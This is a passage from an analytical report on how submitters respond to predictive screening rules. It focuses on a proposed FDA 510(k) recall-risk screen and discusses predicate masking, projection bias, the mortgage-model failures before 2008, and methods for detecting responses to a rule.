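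In this example the makers know the threshold, but Zhalechian and colleagues want to keep theirs secret. Suppose the makers know only that it lies somewhere between 13% and 23%, with every value equally likely. Each point off a score in that range raises the chance of clearance by 10 percentage points. If clearance is worth $200,000, a maker gains $20,000 per point but spends $50,000 to remove it, so nobody masks. If clearance is worth $1 million, the gain is $100,000 per point, and makers push their scores down to 13%. Even those who started between 13% and 18%, and would have passed anyway, now pay to disguise their devices. Secrecy therefore works well when the stakes are low, but it can lead more submitters to mask when the stakes are high.

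### Choosing a predicate

In practice, manufacturers can't lower their scores one point at a time. The easiest feature to change in a 510(k) submission is probably the predicate.

Zhalechian and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that produced it, to see which features their model relies on. Two of the strongest predictors were the number of Class 2 recalls among the predicates and the score that gives more weight to recent recalls. The age of the predicates also mattered. The manufacturer influences all three when it chooses which predicates to cite.

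Under the FDA's 2023 draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, a manufacturer should list the valid predicates for its device, then narrow the list to the one it will cite.

Switching a finished device from a predicate with a recent recall to one without is masking. The manufacturer may have to pay for new comparison tests, but these are likely to cost much less than developing a new device.

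The manufacturer could also name a predicate with no recalls and cite the recalled device as a "reference device". The FDA doesn't count reference devices as predicates, but it lets applicants use them to support parts of a submission, such as the choice of test methods. The 510(k) model's recall features are built from predicates, so they are not designed to capture a link to the recalled device through this route.

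Manufacturers have limited freedom to choose a predicate. The FDA decides whether a predicate is valid, and a less similar one will need more data to support it. In some product types, every plausible predicate may have had a recall. The law also bars manufacturers from relying on a device that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded, but many devices with recalls remain legal predicates.

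Since recent predicates tend to raise the score, a firm could also lower it by citing only older devices. In 2018, however, the FDA was looking for ways to move manufacturers towards newer predicates, and considered publishing a list of devices cleared on the basis of predicates more than ten years old. After public comments it decided that age alone was a poor guide. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a recent software device is more likely to have modern protection against cyberattacks. A software firm that switched to an old predicate to lower its score would be comparing its product with one that predates those protections.

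Keeping the model secret would give limited protection, because Zhalechian and colleagues built their dataset from public FDA records and their article describes the predictors. A large manufacturer could assemble similar data, fit its own approximate model and try out each valid predicate before choosing one. Plain logistic regression would be good enough. The manufacturer would still have to guess the thresholds, but it could learn about them from the decisions on its own submissions. Small firms would find this harder, so the screen might end up strictest for the manufacturers that know least about it.

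The FDA's guidance would encourage some of the same changes. It recommends predicates that

- the FDA cleared using well-established methods,
- meet or exceed expectations for safety and performance,
- have no unresolved safety problems related to their use or design, and
- have had no design-related recall.

The FDA believes these practices will lead to safer devices over time, but that depends on manufacturers choosing the predicate before they design the device.

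For now the guidance puts little pressure on submitters. It is non-binding, and in March 2026 the FDA still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". The FDA device centre's list, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put it under "Under Construction", a heading for documents the agency intends to develop as resources permit, outside its two priority lists. The top priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A screen that rejected devices because of their predicates' recalls would give submitters a far stronger reason to switch predicates.

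### When the incentive makes things better

The same wish for a better score can lead a submitter to reduce the true risk. This happens when the feature is a cause of the outcome and the submitter changes the feature itself. For example, a borrower who pays off a credit card before applying for a loan is a safer borrower because their monthly payments have gone down. Moving the debt to an account the lender can't see may improve the score, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

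Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat the response to screening as a choice between kinds of effort. A student can raise a grade by studying or by cheating, and the teacher sees only the grades. The teacher can get the student to study only if no other mix of activities produces the same grades with less effort. They show that if any reasonable scoring rule can bring about a particular kind of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. A more complicated model therefore has no advantage in encouraging improvement. The organisation's choice of features and weights matters more.

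Choosing those weights requires causal knowledge. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) show in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. A model that only predicts can do without this knowledge. If devices with recalled predicates are themselves recalled more often, a predicate's recall helps predict the new device's, whether the predicate passed on a fault or merely belongs to a risky product type. But the reason for the correlation matters once manufacturers respond to the model. Starting from a different predicate could prevent a recall if the new device would otherwise have copied a faulty part, but it would not help if the whole product type is risky.

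The manufacturer's own recall costs matter too. Consider a screen whose score falls whenever a design gets safer, which is not generally true of the 510(k) model. Masking costs $50,000 per point and a safer design costs $120,000 per point, but the safer design also reduces the chance of paying for a recall:

| Cost of a recall to the maker | Saving per point of true risk | Net cost of a safer design, per point | Cheapest way to lower the score |
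|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | Masking |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | Safer design |
| $15 million | $150,000 | −$30,000 | Safer design, even without a screen |

In this example, the screen causes improvement only among firms for which a recall would cost between $7 million and $12 million. Firms with lower recall costs find masking cheaper, while those with higher costs would adopt the safer design even without the screen because it pays for itself. If masking cost twice as much, the lower limit would fall to $2 million. Checking what submitters report makes masking more expensive, so an organisation can get more improvement this way without changing the score.

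Recall costs vary. Zhalechian and colleagues mention a $121 million settlement over recalled pelvic mesh, while some recalls only require the manufacturer to correct a device. They hope that openness will lead to safer designs, which is plausible for predictors that depend on a device's design, but few of the model's predictors do.

### Substance and polish

In academic journals, the balance between masking and improvement can change while the rule stays the same. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models how authors divide their effort between substance (the work behind a paper) and presentation. The chance of endorsement rises by s for each unit of substance and by t for each unit of presentation (the paper uses different symbols). Authors have limited resources, so effort spent on one leaves less for the other.

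Rewarding presentation a little does no harm, because the reward for substance still dominates. But if t/s, the reward for presentation relative to substance, is too high, authors neglect the substance. In the simplest version of the model, the limit is κ/ρ, where κ is how much effort presentation takes and ρ is how strongly the two kinds of work compete. Suppose κ/ρ is 1.2 and reviewers' habits put t/s at 0.8. The journal then encourages substantive work. If AI tools halve κ and ρ stays the same, the limit falls to 0.6, and the same reviewing habits now discourage substantive work.

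Reviewers seem to reward presentation. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language edit and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. Editing may also have made the contribution easier to see, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of polish alone.

Another cited result suggests that some screens give authors little reason to improve their papers. In a journal run by AI agents, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also flagged 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The sample is small, but if the pattern held more widely, correcting a flawed paper would lower its chance of being flagged only from about 69% to 63%.

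### People who expect an AI assessor

Most of this evidence comes from models, but experiments have also tested how people behave when they think an AI is judging them. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. The basic design compares people who expect an AI to assess them with people who expect a human to. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions.

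The researchers trace this to a common belief that AI systems give weight to analytical traits. The participants were therefore responding to their assumptions about the assessor's criteria, and a system with different criteria could have produced the same behaviour. Strategic classification usually assumes that submitters know the rule. These studies suggest that submitters may change their behaviour without knowing the rule, and that the changes may not improve their scores.

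The comparison is close to the one that a projected gain depends on, because human assessors usually made the decisions in the historical pool. If applicants describe themselves differently when they learn that an AI will read the application, a model built on old applications will receive different features from its first day of use. It is less clear how far this applies to companies, because a person can easily change how they describe their own character, while a manufacturer has to support its claims with test data and employs specialists who study the regulator's actual rules.

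### What decides which response dominates

Submitters will usually choose whichever way of getting a favourable decision takes the least money and effort, so masking will be the most common response when a feature is easy to change and hard for the organisation to check. If masking takes a lot of money or effort, those who are able to improve will do so, and some of the others will not submit.

Each response also requires different knowledge. A firm can decide to stay away knowing only that its chances are poor. It can mask effectively only if it knows which features count and roughly where the threshold is. A firm can respond by improving even if it knows little about the rule, provided that better quality reliably leads to a better score, but it needs some reason to believe this.

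Higher stakes tend to encourage more and better masking and to attract weak submissions. In the device example, raising the value of clearance from $200,000 to just over $1 million increased the number of disguised devices from 20 to 100. In the model of journals, doubling the reward halved the minimum chance of acceptance at which authors were willing to submit. Higher stakes can also encourage improvement, but only where improving costs less than the alternatives.

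Manufacturers' early response to a screen may be worse than their later one, because they can withhold a device or cite a different predicate within weeks but may need years to develop a safer device. Many of the devices submitted in the first year will already have finished designs when the screen begins, so citing a new predicate for them can only be masking. Firms that are just starting a project have more room to make real improvements.

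If the FDA adopted the 510(k) screen as proposed, manufacturers would most likely respond first by changing predicates, especially large manufacturers with several valid ones to choose from. Some firms with no clean predicate would not submit, if they could tell that their scores were too high. Making devices safer would probably be the last and smallest of the three responses, because a safer design does little to lower the score.

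## What changed submissions do to a projected gain

Manufacturers' responses can make a projection wrong in either direction. Recalls exceed the replay's estimate if manufacturers disguise risky devices and fall below it if they make devices safer.

### The bias and its parts

The bias of a projection is the projected gain minus the actual gain:

bias = gain(θ, D0) − gain(θ, D(θ))

As before, D0 is the historical pool and D(θ) is the population that results from using the screen θ. A positive bias means the projection was too optimistic.

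To split the bias by cause, change the pool one response at a time. Let D1 be the historical pool after some submitters have stayed away and others have joined. Let D2 be the same pool after masking as well. Adding improvement then gives D(θ), and

bias = [gain(θ, D0) − gain(θ, D1)] + [gain(θ, D1) − gain(θ, D2)] + [gain(θ, D2) − gain(θ, D(θ))]

The brackets are the effects of participation, masking and improvement, in that order. They always add up to the bias, because the gains on D1 and D2 cancel. The masking effect is normally positive, since disguised devices escape rejection, while the improvement effect is negative. The participation effect can be positive or negative, so the bias has no fixed sign.

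The gain from a device screen can be defined as the reduction in the number of marketed devices that are later recalled, compared with having no screen. The projected gain and the actual gain are both measured from the same no-screen number, so that number cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The bias is therefore the number of later-recalled devices on the market after manufacturers respond, minus the projected number.

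### Four responses, per 10,000 submissions

The test set that Zhalechian and colleagues used has about 1,030 devices with a recall per 10,000 submissions. Of those 10,000, the rule accepts 2,845, including 92 with a recall, and rejects 1,210, including 340 with a recall. The other 5,945 go to committees, which clear them all in the replay, including 598 with a recall. So 690 devices with a recall reach the market.

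The 340 that the rule stops are the published improvement of 32.9%. The recall rate per device on the market falls by only 24%.

The scenarios below are illustrations with invented response sizes, since nobody has measured how manufacturers would respond to this screen. "Would-be rejects" are the 1,210 devices that the rule would reject if nobody changed anything.

| Response | Devices on the market | Of these, with a recall | Recall rate | Fall in recalls from 1,030 | Devices with a recall that the rule rejects |
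|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the projection) | 8,790 | 690 | 7.9% | 33% | 340 |
| Half of would-be rejects stay away | 8,790 | 690 | 7.9% | 33% | 170 |
| Half of would-be rejects mask | 9,395 | 860 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 170 |
| 1,000 extra low-risk devices arrive | 9,790 | 720 | 7.4% | 30% | 340 |
| Makers fix a quarter of recall-bound devices | 8,790 | 518 | 5.9% | 50% | 255 |

If the makers of half the devices that the rule would reject don't submit them, the bias is zero. The same devices stay off the market, but 605 of them were never submitted. The rule's own rejections now account for only 170 of the 340 recalls prevented, so an agency that counted only those would conclude that the screen had achieved half of what its designers promised. The agency would also overlook that about 435 of the withheld devices would never have had a recall, and that their makers have no rejection to appeal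 against.

Suppose instead that masking moves the same 605 devices into fast acceptance. The fast group grows from 2,845 to 3,450 devices, and its recall rate rises from 3.2% to 7.6%. The screen now prevents 16.5% of recalls, half the projected share. But the workload cut stays at 40.5%, because the rule still decides the same number of files without a committee. The agency would see the expected time savings within the first month, but the extra recalls would take years to appear.

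This scenario assumes that the disguised devices are as risky as the average device that would otherwise be rejected. If makers of devices near the threshold are more likely to disguise them, the disguised devices will be less risky than that. At a 20% recall rate, the 605 devices would lead to 121 recalls, and the screen would still prevent 21% of recalls.

Getting from a score above 17.7% to one below 6.0% also takes a big change. In their *Electronic Companion to “Harmonizing Safety and Speed”*, Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles report an average of 2.84 Class 2 recalls among the predicates of devices with a recall that the rule rejects, and 0.07 for devices without a recall that it accepts. A clean predicate would remove that difference, but the maker can't change the device's specialty or product type, which also affect the score. Some makers would therefore reach only the middle band.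 If committees cleared their devices, as the replay assumes, the loss of safety would be the same, and 605 more files would reduce the workload cut to 34.5%.

The third scenario adds 1,000 devices with a 3% risk, all of which get fast acceptance. The recall rate on the market falls from 7.9% to 7.4%, although no device has become safer and 30 more are recalled. The workload cut, as a share of submissions, rises from 40.5% to 46%, although committees read as many files as before. The extra devices may well be useful to patients, but an agency that judged the screen by these two percentages would get credit just for attracting easy files.

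In the last scenario, makers fix a quarter of the devices that would have had a recall, spread evenly across the three bands. The devices' scores stay the same because the model has no predictors for engineering quality. Recalls fall by 50%, well above the projected 33%, but the rejections become less accurate. Of the 1,210 rejected devices, 955 would be harmless, compared with 870 in the projection. The additional 85 are devices that their makers had fixed.

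Real responses would be mixed, and the amount attributed to each would depend on the order of calculation. Suppose half of the would-be rejects mask and makers also fix a quarter of all recall-bound devices, including the disguised ones. Then 645 recall-bound devices reach the market, 45 fewer than projected. If the analyst counts masking first, masking adds 170 devices and improvement removes 215. If the analyst counts improvement first, improvement removes about 173 and masking adds about 128. Both orders are correct, so an analyst who reports the parts should also give the order. The projection is nearly right in this case only because two large errors happen to offset each other.

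### When the screen could do harm

In these scenarios the screen is never worse than no screen, because the committees in the replay would have cleared every device anyway. Masking could do more damage if it also helped the devices that the FDA now refuses.

The historical pool lacks those devices, so Zhalechian and colleagues added synthetic refused devices equal to 5% of the pool and assumed that every one would have had a recall. The projected improvement fell from 32.9% to between 23.9% and 30.8%, depending on the risk the model assigned to the synthetic devices. But they drew all of these devices from the riskier part of the pool, so none could qualify for fast acceptance.

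With masking, some refused devices could get fast acceptance. On the same assumptions, there are about 500 refused devices per 10,000 submissions. If 340 of them got fast acceptance, the screen's entire gain would be cancelled. If half of the devices that would otherwise be rejected were also masked, 170 would be enough.

These figures are pessimistic. The FDA refuses some devices because their predicates are invalid, and the proposed screen would come after that check. A brief human review of accepted devices might catch others. If refused devices had the same 28% recall rate as the would-be rejects, accepting all 500 would add only 140 recalls.

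### Savings that rest on a few recalls

The projected savings are more fragile than the recall count, because a small number of devices account for much of the money. In the test set, four medical specialties make up about $5.3 billion of the $5.5 to $5.6 billion total, and orthopaedics alone makes up $2.3 billion, or about 41%. If orthopaedics has its usual share of the test set, its savings come from only about 34 of the 325 recalled devices that the rule stopped, or about $67 million per device. If the makers of 17 of these devices masked successfully, the number of recalls prevented would fall by 5% and the savings by about 20%.

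Costs probably also vary within a specialty. Medicare claims don't identify individual devices, so Zhalechian and colleagues priced every recalled unit at the average for its specialty. A few expensive products could account for most of the true total.

Manufacturers whose products would be the most expensive to recall would also have the strongest reason to mask, because selling many units at a high price makes both a recall more expensive and clearance more valuable. If half of the manufacturers facing rejection masked, the savings could therefore fall by much more than half.

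### Why more data doesn't help

The range of $5.5 to $5.6 billion reflects only one uncertainty. The Medicare data had no prices for some specialties, such as radiology, so the researchers tried a low and a high estimate for those. The range doesn't account for any change in what manufacturers submit.

A confidence interval has the same limitation, because it describes how much an estimate would vary between random samples from the same population. The rule rejected 325 of the 988 test-set devices with a recall (32.9%), and the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 36%. In the masking scenario the actual figure is 16.5%, far outside that interval.

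The total error in a projection is

estimate − gain(θ, D(θ)) = [estimate − gain(θ, D0)] + [gain(θ, D0) − gain(θ, D(θ))]

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. The second is the bias, which doesn't depend on the sample size. With a test set a hundred times as large, the interval would extend only 0.3 points either side of the estimate, but the estimate would be just as biased, and readers might trust it more because the interval is narrower.

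A random split between training and test data also hides ordinary change over time. Suppose 8% of devices from the first half of the study period are recalled, and 12% from the second half. A random split gives the training and test sets the same mixture of years, so a model that predicts 10% on average looks well calibrated. But if the newer rate persists, 12% of next year's devices will be recalled. An analyst who fitted the model to the first half and tested it on the second would find that it predicted 8% when the true rate was 12%.

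Even a split by date would not show the response to the screen, because the whole archive predates it.

### Mortgage models before the financial crisis

Errors of this kind have occurred on a large scale. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised, or sold to investors, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

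Investors priced the loans on reported features, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to look further, for example at whether the borrower could soon lose their job or whether an appraiser inflated the home's value. It has much less reason to do so if it sells the loan, because investors can't verify such information and won't pay for it. As securitisation spread, lenders made riskier loans to borrowers with the same reported features.

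In this report's terms, the lenders were the submitters and the investors' default models were the screen. The effect resembles masking because loans that looked safe became riskier, but nobody had to falsify a feature.

The figures below come from the 2009 working-paper version of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was still fairly low. They then used the model, unchanged, to predict how many later borrowers would default within two years.

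| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2004, the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, which helped halve the predicted default rate, but the actual rate fell only from 16.0% to 13.9%. Defaults on loans made in 2006 were more than four times the prediction.

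A random split would have hidden all this. The average prediction of a logistic regression with a constant term matches the average default rate in its training data, so if the researchers had pooled all ten years and split them at random, the average error on the test set would have been close to zero.

Falling house prices explain part of the error. To allow for them, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, which cut the error for 2006 from 25.5 to 15.1 points. They then added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, and the error fell to 6.1 points. For 2005, the same steps cut the error from 14.7 to 8.3 and then to 4.9 points. House prices can't explain the errors for 2001 to 2004, because national prices did not fall within two years of those loans.

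Other results in the working paper point to the lenders' behaviour. Information outside the file should matter most when the file is thin, and the model did worse on loans with little documentation of the borrower's income or assets. With yearly refitting, the 2006 error was 20.1 points for these loans and 9.8 for fully documented ones. As a control, the researchers tested a model on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before the main rise in securitisation. Fitted to the preceding years, it was off by only about one point.

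Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2013), in *Delinquency model predictive power among low-documentation loans*, found a similar pattern at one major mortgage bank. Their models lost predictive power throughout the housing boom and were weaker for low-documentation loans.

However, securitisation can't fully explain such failures. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Both logistic regression and machine learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from years they weren't trained on, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes over time in how borrowers' features relate to the events that trigger default, such as a fall in house prices.

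Some of the error in the table would therefore probably have occurred even if lenders had not changed their behaviour. The gap between low-documentation and fully documented loans is still good evidence that the change in behaviour contributed, especially as Rajan and colleagues report that the gap remained after they allowed for house prices. But we can't tell from the study exactly how much of the 25.5 points came from lenders responding to how investors priced loans.

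The two papers also differ on whether a longer history helps. Rajan and colleagues expect it to make matters worse, because it mixes data from periods when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training data from a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Varied data may help with a recurring change such as a housing cycle. It is less likely to help a regulator about to launch its first screen, because the response to that screen has never happened before.

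### Reporting a range and a break-even point

An organisation can't know in advance how submitters will respond, but it can publish how the gain depends on the response. For the 510(k) screen, let m be the share of would-be rejects that mask successfully and q the share of recall-bound devices that makers fix. If the disguised devices have average risk and the fixes are spread evenly, the number of devices with a recall on the market, per 10,000 submissions, is

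(690 + 340m) · (1 − q)

Comparing this with the 1,030 that would reach the market without a screen gives the share of recalls prevented:

| Would-be rejects that mask | No devices fixed | 10% fixed | 25% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 25% | 37% |
| 75% | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| All | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The published figure is the top left cell. Masking would probably come before improvement, so results in the first years would more likely fall further down the left-hand column.

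A break-even response is the point at which the screen stops being worth having. Suppose the FDA would adopt the screen only if it prevented at least 20% of recalls. With no improvement, the screen would fail this test once more than 39% of would-be rejects masked. The FDA would then need to judge only whether masking would exceed 39%, rather than forecast it exactly. Similarly, if half of the would-be rejects masked, makers would have to fix about 20% of recall-bound devices to restore the projected gain.

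The same approach can be applied to a cost that the study leaves out, that of rejecting harmless devices. The projected savings are about $17 million for each recalled device that the rule rejects. The rule also rejects 870 harmless devices for every 340 recalled ones, so on these figures the savings exceed the omitted cost if each mistaken rejection costs manufacturers and patients less than about $6.7 million. In the improvement scenario, where the rejections are less accurate, this limit falls to about $4.6 million.

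Analysts could also use the archive to estimate how much masking is possible. For each device that the rule rejects, they could find the predicate with the fewest recalls among earlier devices of the same product type, substitute it for the real one, and rescore the device. The share of these devices whose scores drop below 17.7% would be a rough upper limit on masking through predicates, because the FDA would not accept every substitute. If only 15% of would-be rejects could escape, a projection of 28% to 33% would be reasonable, provided manufacturers had no other easy way to lower their scores. If 80% could escape, the lower end of the range would be about 7%.

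## Telling a response to the rule from other change

Suppose the FDA adopts the 510(k) screen and finds that, of the devices it accepts quickly, 5% are later recalled, when the replay projected 3.2%. If stricter inspections have uncovered more faults, the FDA can update the scores and expect the new ones to hold until something else changes. If manufacturers have switched predicates, an update may lead them to change some other feature, and the agency may soon need another update. A broken data feed may also have lost some predicate recalls, making risky devices look safe. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the same observed shift may call for retraining or recalibration if the population has changed, but for a repair if a table or pipeline is faulty.

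A before-and-after comparison can't tell these causes apart, because it measures only their combined effect.

Standard drift alarms have the same limitation. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on simulated data in which the model's own predictions changed later cases. The alarm that monitors the features detected all but the weakest effects, but it would also have gone off for an outside change. The alarm that monitors the model's error rate missed them all, because in these simulations the effects didn't make the model less accurate.

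To separate the causes, an organisation needs some evidence of what would have happened without the rule.

### Introducing the rule in stages

One way to get this evidence is to start the rule on different dates in different offices or product groups. Those that don't have the rule yet show what would probably have happened without it.

Suppose the FDA does this with three groups of devices and tracks the share of submissions that cite a recalled predicate. It knows this share as soon as the submissions arrive, but recalls of the devices themselves may take years.

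| Product group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (screened from year 2) | 40% | 28% | 23% |
| B (screened from year 3) | 30% | 26% | 15% |
| C (not yet screened) | 35% | 31% | 29% |

In year 2 the share fell by 12 points in group A and by 4 points in B and C, which had no screen that year. The fall in B and C was perhaps due to the FDA's guidance on predicates. The estimated effect of the screen in A is therefore 8 points, which a before-and-after comparison would have overstated by half. In year 3 the share fell by 11 points in B and 2 in C, so the estimate for B is 9 points. Over both years it fell by 17 points in A and 6 in C. The estimated effect in A therefore grew from 8 points in year 2 to 11 by year 3, so manufacturers there were still adjusting.

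For the same reason, A is a poor comparison for B in year 3. The share in A fell by 5 points that year, partly in response to the screen, so using A as the comparison would underestimate the effect in B, putting it at 6 points.

The estimates assume that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the screen. The equal falls in B and C in year 2 provide some support for this. But if the FDA had started with group A because its figures were unusually bad in year 1, those figures might have improved anyway. Choosing the order at random helps, though with only three groups a single product scandal could still distort the result. Thousands of submissions per group would not solve this, because the scandal would affect many submissions in the same group at once.

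Manufacturers who expect the screen may also respond before it reaches them. If such early responses account for 3 of the 4 points in B and C, the outside change was 1 point and the true effect in A was 11 points, not 8.

Once screening has started in the last group, no unscreened group is left for comparison. A three-year rollout can show how firms change their predicates, but it will probably end before they have designed safer devices and before most of the relevant recalls occur.

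### Spillovers between groups

A staged rollout also measures the rule's effect correctly only if the rule doesn't affect the groups that don't yet have it. Consider a lender with two branches, each with 1,000 applications, of which 200 are risky. It introduces a screen at one branch, and 50 risky applicants go to the other branch instead. The risky share falls to 15.8% at the screened branch (150 of 950) and rises to 23.8% at the other (250 of 1,050). The lender still has 400 risky applications out of 2,000, even though the branches now differ by 8 points. If it then introduced the screen at both branches, those applicants could no longer avoid it by switching branches, and the comparison can't predict what they would do instead.

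Here the spillover exaggerates the effect. Spillover can also hide a real effect, for example if consultants who learn to choose cleaner predicates for screened firms give unscreened firms the same advice. Separating the groups further reduces both problems. A lender could stage the rollout by region instead of by branch, but would then have fewer groups to compare.

### Randomising submitters or cases

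The FDA could instead choose half of manufacturers at random and tell them that all their submissions for the next several years will face the screen. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so later differences in how many devices they submit, which predicates they cite and how many recalls they have would be effects of the screen. This comparison would capture all the responses discussed above, provided that firms know their group early enough to act on it.

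A short experiment would be misleading, because screened firms could hold back risky devices until it ended. Spillovers are also hard to prevent, since one firm's cleared device can serve as another firm's predicate. And firms may object to facing different rules from their competitors.

It is easier to randomise individual cases after they arrive, but this misses everything submitters did beforehand. In the earlier masking example, makers were willing to take up to 4 points off their scores, and disguised 20 devices. Suppose the screen applies to a random half of the files, and the FDA clears the rest as before. Masking now helps only half the time, so makers will remove at most 2 points and disguise 10 devices. These devices would be split roughly equally between the halves, so comparing the halves would show no masking. The experiment would also have halved the amount of masking expected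 under a full rollout.

Randomising cases does measure what a decision does to the outcome afterwards, such as whether a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. (Accepting some cases at random also helps with missing outcomes, a separate problem.) Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases such a test needs. If the outcome rates under the two predictions are a and b, the minimum number of cases per group is

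N = 3.84 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 10% and 12%, this gives about 1,880 cases per group. At that size the expected result is exactly at the cut-off, so the test would detect the difference only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 per group, or roughly two and a half years of 510(k) submissions. An experiment that randomised manufacturers would need more, because devices from the same firm tend to resemble each other.

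Small effects can go undetected even in large samples. Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method on data from a fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. In the men's section, they found that an item's position affected clicks when they used all the data, but they detected this effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. Their method also does not account for outcomes that arrive late, such as recalls.

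A compromise is to vary the rule by type of case and over time. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose that the organisation ignore its model for a while and give every case in one range of a feature a favourable prediction and every case in the next range an unfavourable one. After a set number of cases, it swaps them. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it gets favourable predictions, the predictions are probably the cause. On loan and water-quality data with simulated responses, the method detected nearly all effects except the weakest. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.17% of cases were in the rarer class. It also works poorly if outside changes come faster than the swaps, or if the population has already settled into its response to a model.

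This would not suit a device regulator. The main tests used 100,000 cases, with a swap every 1,000. At 3,000 submissions a year, that would take 33 years, and the swaps would come every four months, too fast for many manufacturers to respond. The FDA would also have to accept devices it believed to be dangerous.

### Comparing features that are easy and hard to change

If no experiment is possible, an organisation can compare features that submitters can easily change, such as a device's predicates, with those they can't, such as its product type. If the average number of predicate recalls falls by 30% within each product type after the model's launch, while the mix of product types stays the same, this suggests that firms are choosing predicates with fewer recalls for the same kinds of device. If the mix changes too, firms may be withholding some kinds of device, or demand may have shifted.

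This comparison is weaker than an experiment because the screen is rarely the only reason to change a feature that is easy to change. The FDA's guidance, for example, also encourages cleaner predicates. The comparison also doesn't separate masking from improvement.

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, separate false reports from real changes by using the fact that only a real change in a feature affects what the feature causes. Their example is Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers have a reason to report illnesses that patients don't have.

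Suppose a certain diagnosis adds $10,000 a year to the cost of care in traditional Medicare, where Zapzalka and colleagues assume there is no such incentive. Among an insurer's otherwise similar patients, those with the diagnosis on file cost only $7,500 more than those without it. If the illness has the same effect on everyone's costs, then

share of false diagnoses = 1 − 7,500 / 10,000 = 25%

The full method allows the effect to vary between patients. It still requires that similar patients respond to the illness in the same way in both datasets, and that no unrecorded factor affects both the illness and the costs. It also assumes that insurers pick patients for false diagnoses at random from those without the illness. If they pick patients who are already expensive, the estimate will be too low.

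In principle, the FDA could compare malfunction reports for devices with clean and recalled predicates, before and after launch. If the gap shrank, some of the newly clean predicates would probably be clean only on paper. But the comparison works only if faults pass from predicate to device.

A regulator may also want to know which submitters to audit. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) shows that you can't determine exactly how willing an insurer is to exaggerate from reported diagnoses alone, because the true rate of illness is unknown. In the paper's example, one insurer reports a diagnosis for 10% of patients when the true rate is 5%, and another reports it for 14% when the true rate is 12%. The second reports the diagnosis more often but exaggerates less. The paper ranks insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients, and the ranking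 is correct under the paper's assumptions. It doesn't give the overall level of gaming, though, because insurers that all exaggerated equally would look the same whether they exaggerated a little or a lot.

### Scores that cluster at a threshold

In the masking example, the 20 makers who disguised their devices all stopped once their scores were just below the 18% threshold. A chart of the scores would show a spike just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

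*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) reports a similar pattern in Colombia. In the 1990s the government began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using household interviews about housing, utilities, education, work and income. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers. Local officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997.

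Camacho and Conover examined the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. For each year they estimated how sharply the number of people dropped just above 47 points. From 1994 to 1997 the estimates were between 0.02 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The estimate jumped to 0.87 in 1998, the first full year after officials had the formula, and reached 1.68 in 2001.

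Timing alone cannot separate a response to the rule from the effects of Colombia's 1999 recession. But a recession should lower scores across a wide range, not create a sudden drop in their distribution at 47. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from separate household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, and found no drop at 47. The formula did not produce the drop either, because the number of answer combinations giving each score, out of roughly 16 billion possible combinations, changed smoothly around the threshold.

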